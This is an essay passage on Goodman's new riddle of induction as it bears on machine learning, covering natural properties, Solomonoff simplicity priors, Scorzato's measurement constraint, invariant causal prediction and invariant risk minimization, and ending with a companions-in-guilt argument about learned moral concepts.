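The small gemstone network learned "green" if the weight on its time bit started at zero, and it had no earlier history with colour. By Goodman's standard, its rule is acceptable only because the engineers' community has entrenched "green". By Lewis's or Boyd's standard, the rule is projectible because it tracks greenness, and would be even if the weight had reached zero by accident. A network might also track a real property that people have no word for.

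Naturalness alone does not rule out shortcuts, such as identifying ships by detecting water. Boyd's account is more useful here because it concerns the mechanism that connects the property with the label. Ships appear on water because people use them there. That reason does not apply in dry dock, but the reasons ships have hulls still do.

How engineers represent their data can determine which things a network treats as similar. The dispute over clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups, is largely about this. One standard method, *k*-means, looks for a chosen number of central points that keep each item close to the centre of its group. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reports David Watson's claim that people learn to identify natural kinds through such algorithms "or something very much like them".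 Tom Sterkenburg, co-author of the no-free-lunch paper, objected that the substantive step is choosing the measure of distance, which happens before the algorithm runs.

The gemstones illustrate Sterkenburg's point. Suppose the distance between two stones is the number of bits on which they differ. If the bits record colour and time, an old green stone is (1, 0), a new green stone is (1, 1) and a new blue stone is (0, 1). The old green stone is at distance 1 from the new green one and 2 from the new blue one. If the bits record grue and time, the same three stones are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the distances swap. With this second encoding, an algorithm that groups near neighbours would put the old green stone with the new blue one.

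Watson replied that the distance measure is part of the algorithm, and that engineers can test whether the resulting groups are stable and hold up on new data. Mollema partly agrees with each, and treats which groups are natural kinds as an empirical question. This seems right, because a distance measure has the same role in the algorithm as Quine's inborn sense of similarity has in a child, and it can also be well or badly adapted to the world.

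Li (2023), in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, turns the point into practical advice. She argues that data ontology, the way people make categories and turn information into data, should be consistent with what they already know about the phenomenon. She connects the grue problem with three difficulties in machine learning, which are the Rashomon effect, where many models often fit the same data equally well; underspecification, where models that do equally well can make opposite predictions later; and the no-free-lunch theorem. Li argues that better categories can mitigate all three, and gives examples from climate science.

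The advice is sensible where scientists know a lot, as they do about climate. It is less useful where nobody yet knows which categories matter, and good inputs don't stop a network from combining them into a gerrymandered rule. Its success also doesn't favour Lewis or Boyd over Goodman, because the categories that scientists trust are usually well entrenched too.

### Whether anyone can check for naturalness

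Goodman at least offered a test that people could apply by looking at past predictions. If successful predictions are the only evidence that a property is natural, then calling a predicate "natural" may mean only that it has worked so far. Burke, in *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, asks how anyone can be sure that the sciences are free of subtler grue-like predicates. People once classed whales as fish based on selected features, and medieval astronomers had long-standing evidence for a system of celestial spheres and epicycles.

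Defenders of natural properties can reply that what makes a predicate projectible is distinct from how people find out that it is, just as an infection is distinct from the fever that is evidence of it. Boyd can add that scientists judge categories by theory as well as by their record of success. An anatomist who finds lungs and mammary glands in a whale has a reason to doubt that "fish" is the right category, even if every earlier prediction about whales has come true. Boyd contrasts this use of theory with what he calls, following Quine, second-order induction, in which people simply infer from past inductions which sorts of category tend to work.

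The reply answers the charge that "natural" is an empty label, but it doesn't give a test that would persuade someone who began with "grue". All our evidence from anatomy and chemistry predates some future *t*, and a determined opponent could restate it in grue-like terms. Goodman's position is hardly better if Dorst is right that counting past uses of "green" already assumes what the word meant. In practice, engineers should look for a mechanism behind a network's learned predicate as well as a good test score, while accepting that their knowledge of mechanisms is also fallible.

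### Dasgupta's objection

Shamik Dasgupta, in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, asks why anyone ought to reason in terms of natural properties, even if they exist and people can identify them. He calls this the problem of missing value. Naturalness is a purely metaphysical status, so its defenders must explain why it should matter to a scientist. Goodman can appeal to people's own practices to explain why they ought to project "green", but this explanation is not open to Lewis's followers, who want the value of naturalness to be independent of human habits.

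Sider reconstructs the general form of Dasgupta's argument by calling grue, bleen and similar properties "shmatural". If a realist says that scientists by definition ought to seek simple generalisations about natural properties, Dasgupta answers that scientists "shmought" to seek simple generalisations about shmatural ones. Both definitions are equally easy to stipulate, so the realist needs some reason to care about "ought" rather than "shmought". The same argument applies to causation and laws, so Boyd's account is no less vulnerable than Lewis's. Dasgupta concludes that the failure of the available explanations favours a return to something like Goodman's view, on which the world has no built-in categories and people project their own onto it.

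One reply is that "shmought" changes the subject, since the question was what scientists ought to do. Sider thinks realists must eventually give this reply, but not at once. People who expect the opposite of whatever they have observed could also say that their policy is what they mean by "reasonable", and this would not reassure anyone about ordinary induction.

Sider's own reply depends on an account of when a statement is objective. Whether a sour apple cocktail is a martini isn't an objective matter, because English speakers could have used "martini" more narrowly without disrupting the word's function, and neither usage fits the structure of the world better. But suppose that Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium, and define "lithium-minus" as lithium apart from that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but the sentence is objectively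 true because lithium-minus is a much less natural property than lithium. Sider concludes that a rival meaning undermines objectivity only if it would serve the same function and is at least as natural as the actual one. "Shmought" is far less natural than "ought", so it doesn't undermine the objectivity of "ought" statements.

Anyone who doubts that naturalness matters will also doubt a definition of objectivity that relies on it. Sider accepts this, and aims only to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, has since argued that objectivity itself has a normative element that no natural facts can capture. If so, Sider's definition omits that element.

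*Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) argues that anti-realists face the same challenge. Goodman's theory makes this plausible. A critic could define "shmentrenchment" so that "grue" has it and "green" lacks it, and then ask why people ought to prefer entrenched predicates. Goodman would answer that this is how people in fact reason, and that nobody can ask for more. But if a realist may also stop justifying at some point, she can stop at naturalness.

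Engineers can set part of this dispute aside because they already have an aim. If they want a network to recognise green stones after *t*, they have reason to prefer one that tracks greenness, whether or not others ought to share that aim.

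## The answer from simplicity

Lewis ranked properties by the length of their definitions, but he relied on metaphysics to choose the vocabulary. Many scientists would keep the ranking and drop the metaphysics. On their view, people should believe the shortest theory that fits the evidence, and the projectible predicates are the ones that appear in it. This version of Occam's razor matches most people's first reaction to "all emeralds are grue", that it is needlessly complicated. Goodman replies that for anyone who starts with "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are green" is the longer hypothesis. The view therefore needs a measure of length that does not depend on vocabulary, and computer scientists have come closest to providing one.

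### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given universal computer, which is a computer that can imitate any other when suitably programmed. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, compares three strings. A very short program can print a million zeroes, and a fairly short one can print the first million binary digits of π. A record of a thousand coin tosses is much shorter than either string, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it, so it is the most complex of the three.

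In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this idea to assign probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of *K* bits is 2⁻ᴷ. A hypothesis of complexity *K* therefore gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts.

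Suppose people examine the first *N* emeralds before *t*. A program for "always green" can be very short, while a program for "green up to emerald *N*, then blue" must also contain the number *N*. If *N* takes 20 bits to specify, the prior odds are about a million to one in favour of green.

The method also has a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Solomonoff induction*. A forecast's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The loss is zero if the forecast was certain and right, and one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half. The learner's total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the average by more than −log₂ *w*, where *w* is that hypothesis's initial weight. This is because the learner's probability for the whole run of data is a sum that includes *w* times the hypothesis's own probability for the same data, so it is at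 least that large. Taking logarithms gives the bound. If a deterministic rule of 300 bits generates the data, the learner will give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 300 times, however long the data run.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that this framework deals with many problems that have troubled other accounts of induction, including Hempel's raven paradox.

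### The invariance theorem and the next emerald

All these numbers depend on the choice of computer or, equivalently, of programming language. The best reply to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This holds because an interpreter written in the first language can run programs written in the second. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives a program in the first with the same output. So no string *x* is more complex in the first language than in the second by more than the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on *x*. The same argument works in reverse. If this constant is 200 bits and the theories being compared run to millions of bits, the choice of language hardly matters. With enough data, learners who started with different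 languages will also eventually make nearly the same forecasts. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that, for such reasons, specialists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only results that hold for every universal machine.

Goodman could accept the theorem and still object, because a difference of 200 bits is large when the question is about one emerald. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 100 bits in a green language and "all emeralds are grue" takes 300. The theorem allows a grue language in which these numbers are swapped. A learner using the green language then starts with odds of 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) to 1 in favour of green, and a learner using the grue language starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Emeralds examined before *t* do not change either learner's odds, because both hypotheses gave each observation a probability of 1.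 The data can outweigh the choice of language only after *t*.

If the first emerald after *t* is green, the grue learner loses about 200 bits on it. Sterkenburg's guarantee allows a total loss of 300 bits, so it holds even though the learner was almost certain of the wrong answer in the case Goodman asked about. A smaller constant would not help much, since 20 bits still allows odds of a million to one in either direction.

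Defenders of simplicity can answer that no single language can give every version of "grue" a short program. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than *k* bits, so in any one language fewer than 2ᵏ switching dates can have programs that short. A learner whose language is tied to one date will go wrong at that date and then recover. This limits how often a bad language leads to error, but it gives a learner no way to tell, before a particular *t*, which language is the bad one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which is sympathetic to Solomonoff, includes grue among the problems that deserve more work.

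The method is also difficult to use because no program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so real learners have to use approximations. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any such predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that relying on approximations undermines the appeal to convergence, because computable approximations do not always converge on the same forecasts.

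### Müller's search for a neutral computer

If some computers were more natural than others, a learner could use one of those. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for a mathematical way to identify them. In his example, an ordinary universal computer gives a string of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2 to the power of −1,000,000. A second computer prints this string whenever its program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, the second computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half.

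The second computer looks rigged, perhaps because it is hard for other computers to imitate. Müller noticed that the second computer needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary computer, whereas the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the second. To test whether unnatural computers are the ones that are hard to imitate, Müller studied a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit, and the walk moves to whichever computer it now imitates. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would measure naturalness, and averaging over all the computers would give probabilities that did not depend on any particular one.

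He proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless chain of universal computers in which the walk passes from the *i*th to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that chance of following it forever. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable shares, but systematically renaming the outputs of every computer in such a set gives another set that could equally well be called the natural one.

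Müller concludes that every other attempt will fail for the same reason. A physicist who describes a box of gas as a string of bits can list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and the two encodings can give the same gas different complexities. Müller has proved this failure only for his own method, and he argues informally for the wider conclusion. His argument is persuasive, though, because replacing "green" and "blue" with "grue" and "bleen" is the same kind of renaming.

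*Law without law* proves that the set of priors of all universal machines stays the same when the data are recoded in any computable, reversible way that preserves the order in which the bits arrive. Flipping every bit after the *N*th is such a recoding, and it turns "always green" into "green up to emerald *N*, then blue". So for every machine whose prior favours green for the next emerald, there is another whose prior favours blue by the same amount.

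Müller accepts that there is no correct machine and relates this to Goodman's riddle. He therefore counts as a prediction only what follows on every machine. Some predictions meet this standard, because every machine's prior gives a computable regularity a high probability of continuing once it has held for long enough. The same is true of the grue regularity, however. Müller expects the green regularity to become highly probable sooner because it is simpler, but which one is simpler depends on the machine. By his own standard, then, the theory makes no prediction about the first emerald after *t*.

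*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the machine that produces it. This would give everyone the same answer. But the choice between hypotheses would then rest on physics instead of brevity, much as in Lewis's account, and people know physics only by induction.

### Aaronson on grue

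Aaronson approaches the riddle through learning theory in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In Valiant's theorem, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, which is also the number of bits needed to name one of them. This partly justifies Occam's razor, because if all the candidates have short descriptions, there can't be many of them, and few bad ones will fit the data by luck.

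The theorem also shows how many more examples a learner with a poor vocabulary needs. Allowing 200 more bits for each candidate raises the number of examples by 200 × ln 2 / ε, or about 2,800 at an error rate of 5%, which is feasible in many applications. But the theorem does not cover emeralds from after *t*, however many examples from before *t* the learner has.

Aaronson distinguishes a fixed overhead in the length of descriptions from the rate at which they grow as problems get larger. A language without "green" might make descriptions ten times longer, or longer by only a constant amount if its speakers can define "green" once and reuse the definition. Neither increase turns slow growth into exponential growth, but a difference in expressive power can. For someone who had never heard of differential equations, Newton's mechanics would require a huge table of solutions and would look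 no simpler than a theory of epicycles.

Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect", one that matters less as learning problems become more complicated. He also says that complexity theory does not solve the riddle, and that the choice of vocabulary could matter to someone predicting the colour of emeralds. The theory leaves unexplained why concepts like grue go "against the grain of the world". He thinks this question is more about the world than about human concepts, so an analysis of language won't answer it. If he is right, a short description is evidence for a theory only when its vocabulary already suits the world.

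### Scorzato's constraint from measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gets that constraint on vocabulary from measurement. The paper starts with an extreme version of Goodman's trick. For any theory, however complicated, one can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's assumptions are true. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", so if every logically equivalent formulation is allowed, all theories are equally short.

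Scorzato's remedy requires each theory's assumptions to include a basic set of quantities that people can measure directly, and the precision of those measurements. He also requires a single direct measurement to give a central value with a convex range of error around it, meaning a range that contains everything between any two of its members. One thermometer reading can give 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

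Grue fails this test. Suppose a jeweller first examines a green emerald very close to *t*, with a clock accurate to within a minute. In terms of colour and time, the result is a single region covering green stones examined at any moment in that minute. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two, because the stone is grue if the moment came before *t* and bleen if it came after. People can still find out whether a stone is grue, but they do it by combining measurements of colour and time. The two pieces can overlap when the colour measurement is imprecise, but the combined range still fails the test because it is not convex.

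Scorzato defines a theory's *epistemic complexity* as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and preserve every measurement with the same precision. The formulation "Ξ = 0" usually does not qualify, because measurements of Ξ would not have convex errors. One theory is better than another if it is at least as simple and accurate, and clearly better in one of these respects.

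One objection is that someone might build a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato replies that if the device combines a colorimeter with a clock, its true range of error is still split. Reporting a wider range would make the theory less accurate, and reporting a narrower one would overstate the device's precision. A device that worked differently would need new physical laws and a new measurable quantity. Since some things stay green after *t*, the grue theory would need this quantity in addition to the old ones, which would make it more complex.

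He extends the argument to history with a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters must assume that people rarely lie, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could shorten this by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone else and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the new term throughout science without losing accuracy, they would need to know which people in every survey had said they had lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has recorded that.

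The proposal improves on counting symbols. Once scientists agree on what they can measure directly, nobody can make a theory simpler just by inventing a word. But scientists must now choose which measurements to treat as direct, just as they previously had to choose a language. Scorzato leaves this choice to each theory, and grants that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. He is right that people can't invent instruments as freely as they invent words, but all the evidence about instruments also comes from before *t*. Every colorimeter so far has behaved as either a green detector or a grue detector would, since the two would differ only on stones that nobody has examined yet. Physicists can appeal to the laws of optics to say which property a colorimeter detects, but those laws have grue-like rivals too.

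Scorzato could accept this, because he wants to state the rule that scientists follow when they choose between theories, not to show that the next emerald will probably be green. He asks critics for cases where a broad scientific consensus departs from that rule. Goodman set himself much the same task, and simplicity has an advantage over entrenchment in describing how scientists choose. An old theory patched with many exceptions may be better entrenched than a simple new one that fits the same data, but scientists choose the new one.

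A network's inputs are the counterpart of direct measurements. A camera records light, not grueness, so Scorzato's rule gives engineers a reason to supply the gemstone network with a colour bit instead of a grue bit. The rule does not determine which function of those inputs the network will learn. That depends partly on which functions are simple for its design and training procedure, and researchers can measure this simplicity by experiment.

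## The answer from invariance across environments

Short rules can be bad ones to project, because a shortcut, such as detecting water to find ships, may be simpler than the right rule. The fourth answer to the riddle is therefore that a feature is fit for projection if its relation to the label stays the same across environments, the sets of conditions under which people gather data. Philosophers had a version of this idea by the 1970s, and statisticians and computer scientists have since made it into a method for choosing features.

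### If nobody had examined the emerald

The philosophical version is Frank Jackson's 1975 proposal, discussed earlier as a rival to entrenchment. According to slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society, it adds one premise to ordinary induction, that the examined things would still have had the feature if nobody had examined them. For emeralds, this premise is true of "green" but false of "grue".

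The test applies to any property that the examined things share. Suppose someone has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red. Those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them, so the observer should not infer that live lobsters are red. "Red" is well entrenched and fairly natural, so neither entrenchment nor naturalness explains what is wrong with that inference.

Some gerrymandered predicates pass the test, though. Every emeruby that people examined before *t* is a green emerald, and it would have been green even if nobody had examined it, so Jackson's rule permits the conclusion that future rubies will be green. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the condition that the thing would also have stayed in its class if nobody had examined it. That blocks the inference, because an emerald that nobody examined before *t* is not an emeruby. But Peter Godfrey-Smith used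 a similar example to show that slightly changing the definition gets around this condition. If the class contains all emeralds, plus the rubies that nobody examines before *t*, then an examined emerald would have been in the class even if nobody had examined it.

Godfrey-Smith's own rule forbids projecting a feature if the examined things have it because of some further property that other things of the kind lack. In *The independence solution to grue* (2023), Jared Warren objects that this is too strict. The crows people have seen are black because they are rich in melanin, unlike albino crows. Godfrey-Smith's rule would then forbid anyone to infer from many black crows that all crows are black. That inference is reasonable, even though its conclusion is false.

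A more general worry is that someone who starts with "grue" can insist that an examined emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, considers two people who might hold this. The first thinks that a stone's colour depends on whether anybody looks at it. This person disagrees with chemists about emeralds, and everything that science explains about colour counts against the claim. The second accepts all the physical facts but thinks that a world in which the stone is blue is more similar to ours than one in which it is green. Warren replies that this person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would".

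The reply to the first person matters more because it turns Jackson's premise into a causal claim, which people can investigate. Nobody can observe the same emerald both examined and unexamined, but people can compare similar things under different conditions.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a statistical procedure for such comparisons. They start with measurements of a target *Y* and several possible predictors in more than one environment. If *S* is the set of all direct causes of *Y*, and nothing interferes with *Y* itself, then

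*Y* = *g*(predictors in *S*, noise)

holds in every environment, with the same function *g* and the same distribution of noise, however much the predictors vary. An effect of *Y*, or an incomplete list of its causes, need not have such a stable relation to it.

For every subset of the predictors, the procedure fits a regression, which is linear in the main version, and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and identifies as causes only the predictors that belong to every remaining subset. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, every predictor identified as a cause belongs to it, so the chance of identifying even one false cause is at most 5%.

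With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset is not ruled out and the procedure identifies no causes. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes it could identify.

Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists had deleted genes from yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the altered cells than in ordinary ones. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two environments, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

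### Invariant risk minimization

There is no ready list of plausible causes for a photograph's label. No single pixel makes anyone call a picture a ship, and nobody could test every subset of a hundred thousand pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets a network construct its own features, and penalises it if the relation between those features and the label varies between environments.

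Their simplest example has a cause *X*₁, a target *Y* and an effect *X*₂. The cause has variance σ², *Y* is *X*₁ plus noise of the same variance, and *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise of variance 1. If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ alone is *X*₁ itself in both. The best prediction from both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Since *X*₂ predicts *Y* much better than *X*₁ does in both environments, a method that only minimises error will rely on it. But if something later fixes *X*₂ at a million, the prediction that uses *X*₂ becomes absurd, while the prediction from *X*₁ alone is as good as before.

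The practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the network Φ that minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

where the sum runs over the training environments. *R*ₑ(Φ) is the network's average error in environment *e*, and minimising this term alone would be ordinary training. In the second term, *w* is a number that multiplies the network's output, and the derivative measures how fast the error would change if one scaled that output slightly up or down. It is zero if no small rescaling would help in that environment. So the penalty vanishes only if the same output already has the best scale in every environment. The number λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. A network that always outputs zero would incur no penalty, but its errors would make the first term large.

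Unlike simplicity, invariance does not depend on the language used to describe the inputs, which is progress on Goodman's problem about vocabulary. In the ideal version of the method, a way of grouping inputs is invariant if the average label in each group is the same in every environment. If engineers replace a colour bit with a grue bit and keep the time bit, they rename the groups but do not change the labels in them.

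### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

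| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The random flips are essential to the example because without them a network could predict every label from shape alone. The flips make colour predict the training labels better than shape does, and ordinary training then produces a network that sorts mainly by colour.

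The penalty detects colour because colour warrants different degrees of confidence in the two training environments. The network outputs a score, and the best score for something with probability *p* is its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For colour, the best score is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first environment and log 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second, so no single score is best in both. For shape, it is log 3 ≈ 1.10 in each.

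### Too few environments

The digits have one shortcut and two environments, but photographs can have many shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs in a model where some features have a stable relation to the label and *d* others do not. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the invariant predictor is the best solution to the IRM objective only when there are more than *d* environments.

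Suppose, for example, that background and lighting both help to predict the label. Background has a strength of 2 and lighting a strength of 1 in the first environment, and these strengths are swapped in the second. The sum of the two features has a strength of 3 in both environments, so it looks stable. A network that uses this sum alongside the truly stable features incurs no penalty and makes fewer errors than one that leaves it out, but it will do badly in a new environment where both relations reverse.

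The results are worse without the assumption of linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs near the training data, but both stable and unstable features for inputs far from it. Its penalty is tiny, and it matches the ideal predictor on almost all the training data. But in a sufficiently different test environment, it makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained network, and almost all of them can be wrong if the unstable relations have reversed.

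This predictor has the structure of grue, since it follows one rule for observed cases and another for unobserved ones. If we divide the emeralds examined before *t* by mine, country or year, every emerald in every group is both green and grue, so both predicates are perfectly invariant. Testing for invariance can expose a shortcut whose relation to the label varies within the data, but not a grue-like predicate whose exceptions all lie outside the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove only that such predictors exist. Whether training would produce one depends on the network's inductive bias.

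### Comparisons with ordinary training

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, soon published discouraging results about its performance in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. With every method tuned equally carefully, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in environments not seen in training, and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

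IRM even lost its advantage on the coloured digits, where it scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the choice of test environment. The tuning is probably the cause. Engineers usually choose λ and other settings by testing them on held-back examples from the training environments, where colour is useful. IRM won clearly, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with examples from the test environment. They do not consider that a valid way to compare methods, because nobody has those examples in real use.

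Later work has largely confirmed this. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that researchers found the same pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as the reason for re-examining methods that combine several kinds of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a partial explanation: specialised methods do best when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot, as colour does, and struggle when the changes are subtle and involve many features. In that paper's version of the coloured digits, IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from three points (72.0% to 69.0%) with 500 training images to one point (91.0% to 90.0%) with 2,000.

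This does not show that ordinary training has solved the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions where shortcuts mislead, and the best scored 37.9%. The paper also notes that earlier remedies typically require engineers to know the misleading feature in advance.

### Who divides the data

IRM needs examples that someone has already sorted into environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are invariant, so a network given only these cannot be relied on to do the sorting. Their counterexample is a pair of histories for the coloured digits, each with equally many images from two environments.

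| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First history | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Second history | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Pooled data from either history | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are also the same in every other respect. In either history, for example, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the images, and neither agrees in 3.75%. Yet shape is the invariant feature in the first history and colour in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for data of this general kind, however many examples there are.

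They also made a set of images that fits the second history, in which shape is misleading at test. EIIL, which infers environments with the help of an ordinarily trained network, scored 67.2% on the original digits but 17.8% on the new ones. It succeeded on the original digits because of a built-in bias towards shape. Ordinary training, which is biased towards colour, scored 14.5% on the original digits and 80.1% on the new ones. IRM, which was given the true division into environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Even the true division may not be enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found other versions, with colour as the stable feature, in which the practical form of IRM fails.

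The ambiguity goes beyond two possible histories, because people can divide the same set of images in either way. Suppose someone picks at random 8 in 17 of the images whose colour agrees with the label and 2 in 3 of the others, puts these in group A, and puts the rest in group B. Colour then agrees with the label in 80% of A and 90% of B, while shape agrees in 75% of each, so shape is the stable feature. If they instead pick for group A, again at random, 8 in 15 of the images whose shape agrees and 2 in 5 of the others, colour becomes the stable feature. Goodman's question therefore arises again for the predicate people use to divide the inputs, because invariance depends on that predicate even though it does not depend on how they describe the inputs.

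Peters and colleagues rule out such contrived groups by letting people split the data only by something they know is not an effect of the target, for instance because it happened earlier. Both of the groupings above break this rule because they use the label. Lin and colleagues similarly require that the dividing variable add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and that it be able to expose every shortcut. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify land cover from satellite data that excluded Africa, then tested them on Africa. Dividing the training data by latitude and longitude gave 66.1% accuracy, and dividing it by climate gave 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. They explain that climate did less well because it carries its own information about land cover.

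These rules are sensible, but people can apply them only if they already know something about what causes what. A poor division may achieve nothing. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing its own coloured digits, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either, although a greyscale network worked perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a shortcut can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, calls this variation crucial to the method's success. The algorithm in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) can find the theoretically best classifier, but engineers must first give it a diagram of which causal mechanisms may change.

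### Interventions as environments

Experimenters can often avoid sorting data into environments after the fact. When biologists delete a gene in some cells and leave others alone, they create the environments before anyone measures the outcome. If they choose the cells at random, the division cannot be an effect of the outcome. Peters and colleagues do not need to know which variables an intervention changed, as long as it did not act directly on the target. Arjovsky and colleagues also want a predictor to be invariant across all the environments that interventions could produce, as long as the interventions do not change how the label depends, on average, on its causes.

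This is a good reply to the contrived groupings of digits, and it gives some empirical support to Jackson's premise about unexamined emeralds. A jeweller can examine randomly chosen stones in strong or weak light, for a minute or a day, and find that none of this affects their colour. But nobody can intervene before *t* to produce an emerald that people first examine after *t*. Experimenters also have to decide which of their actions count as the same intervention, using predicates such as "deleted this gene", which are already entrenched or, if Lewis is right, fairly natural. Invariance therefore can't replace the other answers to the riddle, but it lets people use a few trusted predicates to test many others. For example, an engineer who trusts the predicate "taken at this hospital" can use it to test thousands of unnamed features.

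Suitable environments are harder to specify for moral concepts. Engineers could collect verdicts on acts from several countries and look for features that predict "wrong" equally well in all of them. The method assumes that the label depends on its causes in the same way in every environment. If people in two countries have different standards of wrongness, that assumption is false, and a feature could fail the test without being a shortcut. To decide whether the countries differ in their circumstances or in their standards, engineers would already need some view of what makes acts wrong.

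## From entrenchment to moral objectivity: the companions-in-guilt argument

A network gets its moral concept from its training, and different labels would have given it a different concept. One argument, which starts from Goodman, is that the concept could still be objective even though its verdicts depend on what somebody happened to put in the data. People also have the concept "green" because of their history, but nobody thinks that the colour of an emerald is therefore a matter of opinion.

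Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, a phrase that comes from J. L. Mackie, who himself denied that there are objective values. Someone who argues this way admits that moral concepts have the suspicious feature, and points out that something we already accept has it too. Applied to networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Green" is projectible because people have a long history of making predictions with it.
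2. Judgments of colour, and predictions about colour, are objective all the same.
3. So a concept can owe its projectibility to its history without losing its objectivity.
4. A network's learned moral concept is projectible, if it is, because of the network's training history.
5. So that history does not show that the concept lacks objectivity.

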